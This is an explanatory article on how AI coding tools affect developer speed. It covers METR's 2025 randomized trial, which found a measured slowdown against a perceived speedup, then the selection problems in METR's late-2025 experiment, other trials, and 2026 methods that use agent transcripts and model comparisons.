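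On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the average task took two hours.

The developers recorded their own working times, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. These times are self-reported too, but a developer only had to say how long a task took, not how long it would have taken otherwise. METR checked the reported times against screen recordings. For the tasks it could compare, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the developers' times gave 24%.

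To estimate the effect of AI, METR fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is her forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment they took 34% longer, and with it 19%.

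### Ten hours saved or six hours lost

Before starting, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. The table converts these figures, and the measured slowdown, to a 40-hour week made up entirely of such tasks. It uses the new-tasks reading, so the 40 hours are the time with AI allowed.

| | Change in time with AI | Hours the work would take without AI | Hours saved |
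|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | −24% | 52.6 | 12.6 |
| Estimate afterwards | −20% | 50 | 10 |
| Measured | +19% | 33.6 | −6.4 |

A developer in this position would report saving ten hours a week, the threshold in Atlassian's survey, while losing more than six. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39%, or 0.8 to 11.2 hours lost a week.

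Few developers spend a whole week on tasks like these. A developer who spent only 6.4 hours a week on them, IDC's figure for coding, would think she was saving 1.6 hours when she was losing about one hour. So even a small saving reported in a survey may be wrong.

The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and finishing eight or nine tasks each with AI allowed barely changed their minds. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists METR asked expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists expected 38%.

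One participant's tasks show why experience didn't correct the error. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a large project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. With AI, he spent just over four hours on a performance problem that he had expected to take 30 minutes. Without AI, he fixed a bug in six minutes that he had expected to take 20. The performance problem might have taken longer without AI, but he did it only once. When forecasts for individual tasks are this far off in both directions, developers can't tell from memory whether AI made them 20% faster or slower.

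### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code.

They warn that this analysis is speculative, since the trial was too small to test each cause properly.

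Developers kept using AI tools that they wrongly believed were helping, and this optimism may have made the slowdown possible. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed it was slowing her down could have stopped. If developers had judged its effect correctly, the worst result should have been roughly no change.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. On the tasks whose recordings METR analysed in detail, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but the time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing outweighed this.

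The jsdom maintainer had similar trouble. The agent ignored his project's conventions when it wrote tests, despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, and it got stuck on simple errors. He found some repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he doesn't think it was faster.

People may well mistake easier or more enjoyable work for faster work. METR heard mixed accounts of whether AI reduced effort, but 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study, so they were probably getting something from it besides speed.

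### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. METR replies that it randomized tasks, not people, and that other reasonable analyses of the 246 tasks give similar results. But the confidence interval for the slowdown starts at only 2%, and it became somewhat wider when METR also accounted for chance differences in which developers took part, so the data may not quite rule out that AI had no effect. The evidence that developers overestimated their savings is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, because even an effect of zero would be far from the 20% saving they reported.

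The developers in the trial were experts working on code they knew unusually well, so METR says the result doesn't show that AI slows down most developers. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done before. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares a change) thought his task would have taken three more hours without AI. The trial is therefore compatible with large savings on unfamiliar code or small new projects.

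Some critics blame the slowdown on lack of practice, since only 44% of participants had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, however, another participant told METR that he had understated his experience and had over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. There is therefore very little evidence on whether practice helps. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to coding agents, doubts that inexperience was a major cause, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn.

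Developers might also have been slower with AI because they used it to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, though the difference could be due to chance. But the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others, which is evidence against extra work as the cause of the slowdown.

### The late-2025 experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomized each task. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that they no longer trust this design to measure the effect of AI.

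| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Hours saved in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the 2025 trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 8.8 |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.7 |

Both groups were faster with AI, but both intervals include no change. The interval for the returning developers overlaps slightly with the one from the earlier trial. Based mainly on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026.

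The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join for that reason, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

This selection effect can hide a large speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six, which cuts her total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If she withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up from the study, METR measures no effect.

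Coding agents made the timing less reliable too. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. For these reasons, especially the missing people and tasks, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup.

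The size of the underestimate is unclear. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD got a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains resembled the biggest in the data. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure, but even this could be too low, because developers kept out tasks with very large savings, such as those that take two hours instead of 20, a 90% saving.

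### Other trials

Most other experiments have found that AI speeds developers up. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) timed developers adding a feature to an unfamiliar Java web application in late 2024. The median time was 30.7% lower for those with an AI assistant. The whole study had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals, but the 30.7% comes only from its first phase, in which AI use was not randomly assigned. The AI group already used AI habitually and liked it, so selection could explain part of the difference.

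In the second phase, new participants were randomly assigned code from one group or the other and extended it without AI. The two sets of code took about equally long to extend, so there was no sign that saving time at first had made more work for the next developer.

Borg and colleagues also review several randomized trials of earlier tools. At Google, 96 developers did a realistic task 21% faster with AI, though the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for skill and familiarity. In trials with almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. METR objects that developers can raise such counts by splitting up their work, and that set tasks are often simpler than real projects. These objections are fair, but they don't show that the savings were imaginary. Developers who know their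 code less well than METR's participants did could easily gain more than they did.

In other studies, too, people tend to report more benefit than researchers measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds positive effects more often in developers' perceptions than in objective or statistical results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which most participants preferred Copilot even though it didn't help them finish faster or succeed more often.

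But people can also underestimate their gains. In a 2023 trial, Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to build a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the participants estimated their gain at only about 35%. So no fixed correction, including METR's 40-point gap, would work for all developers' estimates.

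*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial, suggests another reason why people may misjudge their savings over a longer period. In the trial, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used a coding agent that edited their code, and the others used a limited chatbot that made them write most of it themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked.

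All the students then extended their game using only the chatbot, and those who had used the agent were no faster. The students knew they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A developer who counts the time she saves today could miss time she loses next month changing code she never really understood. The trial used GPT-4.1, an early-2025 model, and had no group without AI, so it can't show how many hours AI saves.

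### Measuring coding agents in 2026

The slowdown METR found in 2025 does not describe the coding agents of late 2026. Participants did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with models that are now several generations old, and worked with the AI on each task instead of running several agents at once. Even in 2025, the jsdom maintainer thought he would have done better to give each of his nine AI-allowed tasks to a separate agent and review the work as it came in.

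In February 2026, METR tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The staff member with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time.

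METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because the transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to Claude. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time the pull requests would have taken without AI.

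The estimates of time without AI are rough too. METR checked the AI's estimates against only 34 human ones. The two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the AI's were usually longer. The method also doesn't count the time a developer spends reading an agent's code without typing, which could make the speedup look larger.

When METR asked several of these staff members how much faster Claude Code made them, all gave lower figures than the transcript method. This is the reverse of the 2025 result, but it doesn't show that they underestimated their gains. The transcript figure also relies on a guess, in this case an AI's, about how long the work would have taken without Claude Code.

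Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises less direct evidence from METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress to AI assistance. Its estimates of that acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. These findings make it hard to believe that AI was still slowing Anthropic's researchers down, but they don't include the number of hours saved.

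METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses randomization again but compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training an AI model, and were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task than they would be without AI, the total speedup from Fable 5 was larger than 1.8x.
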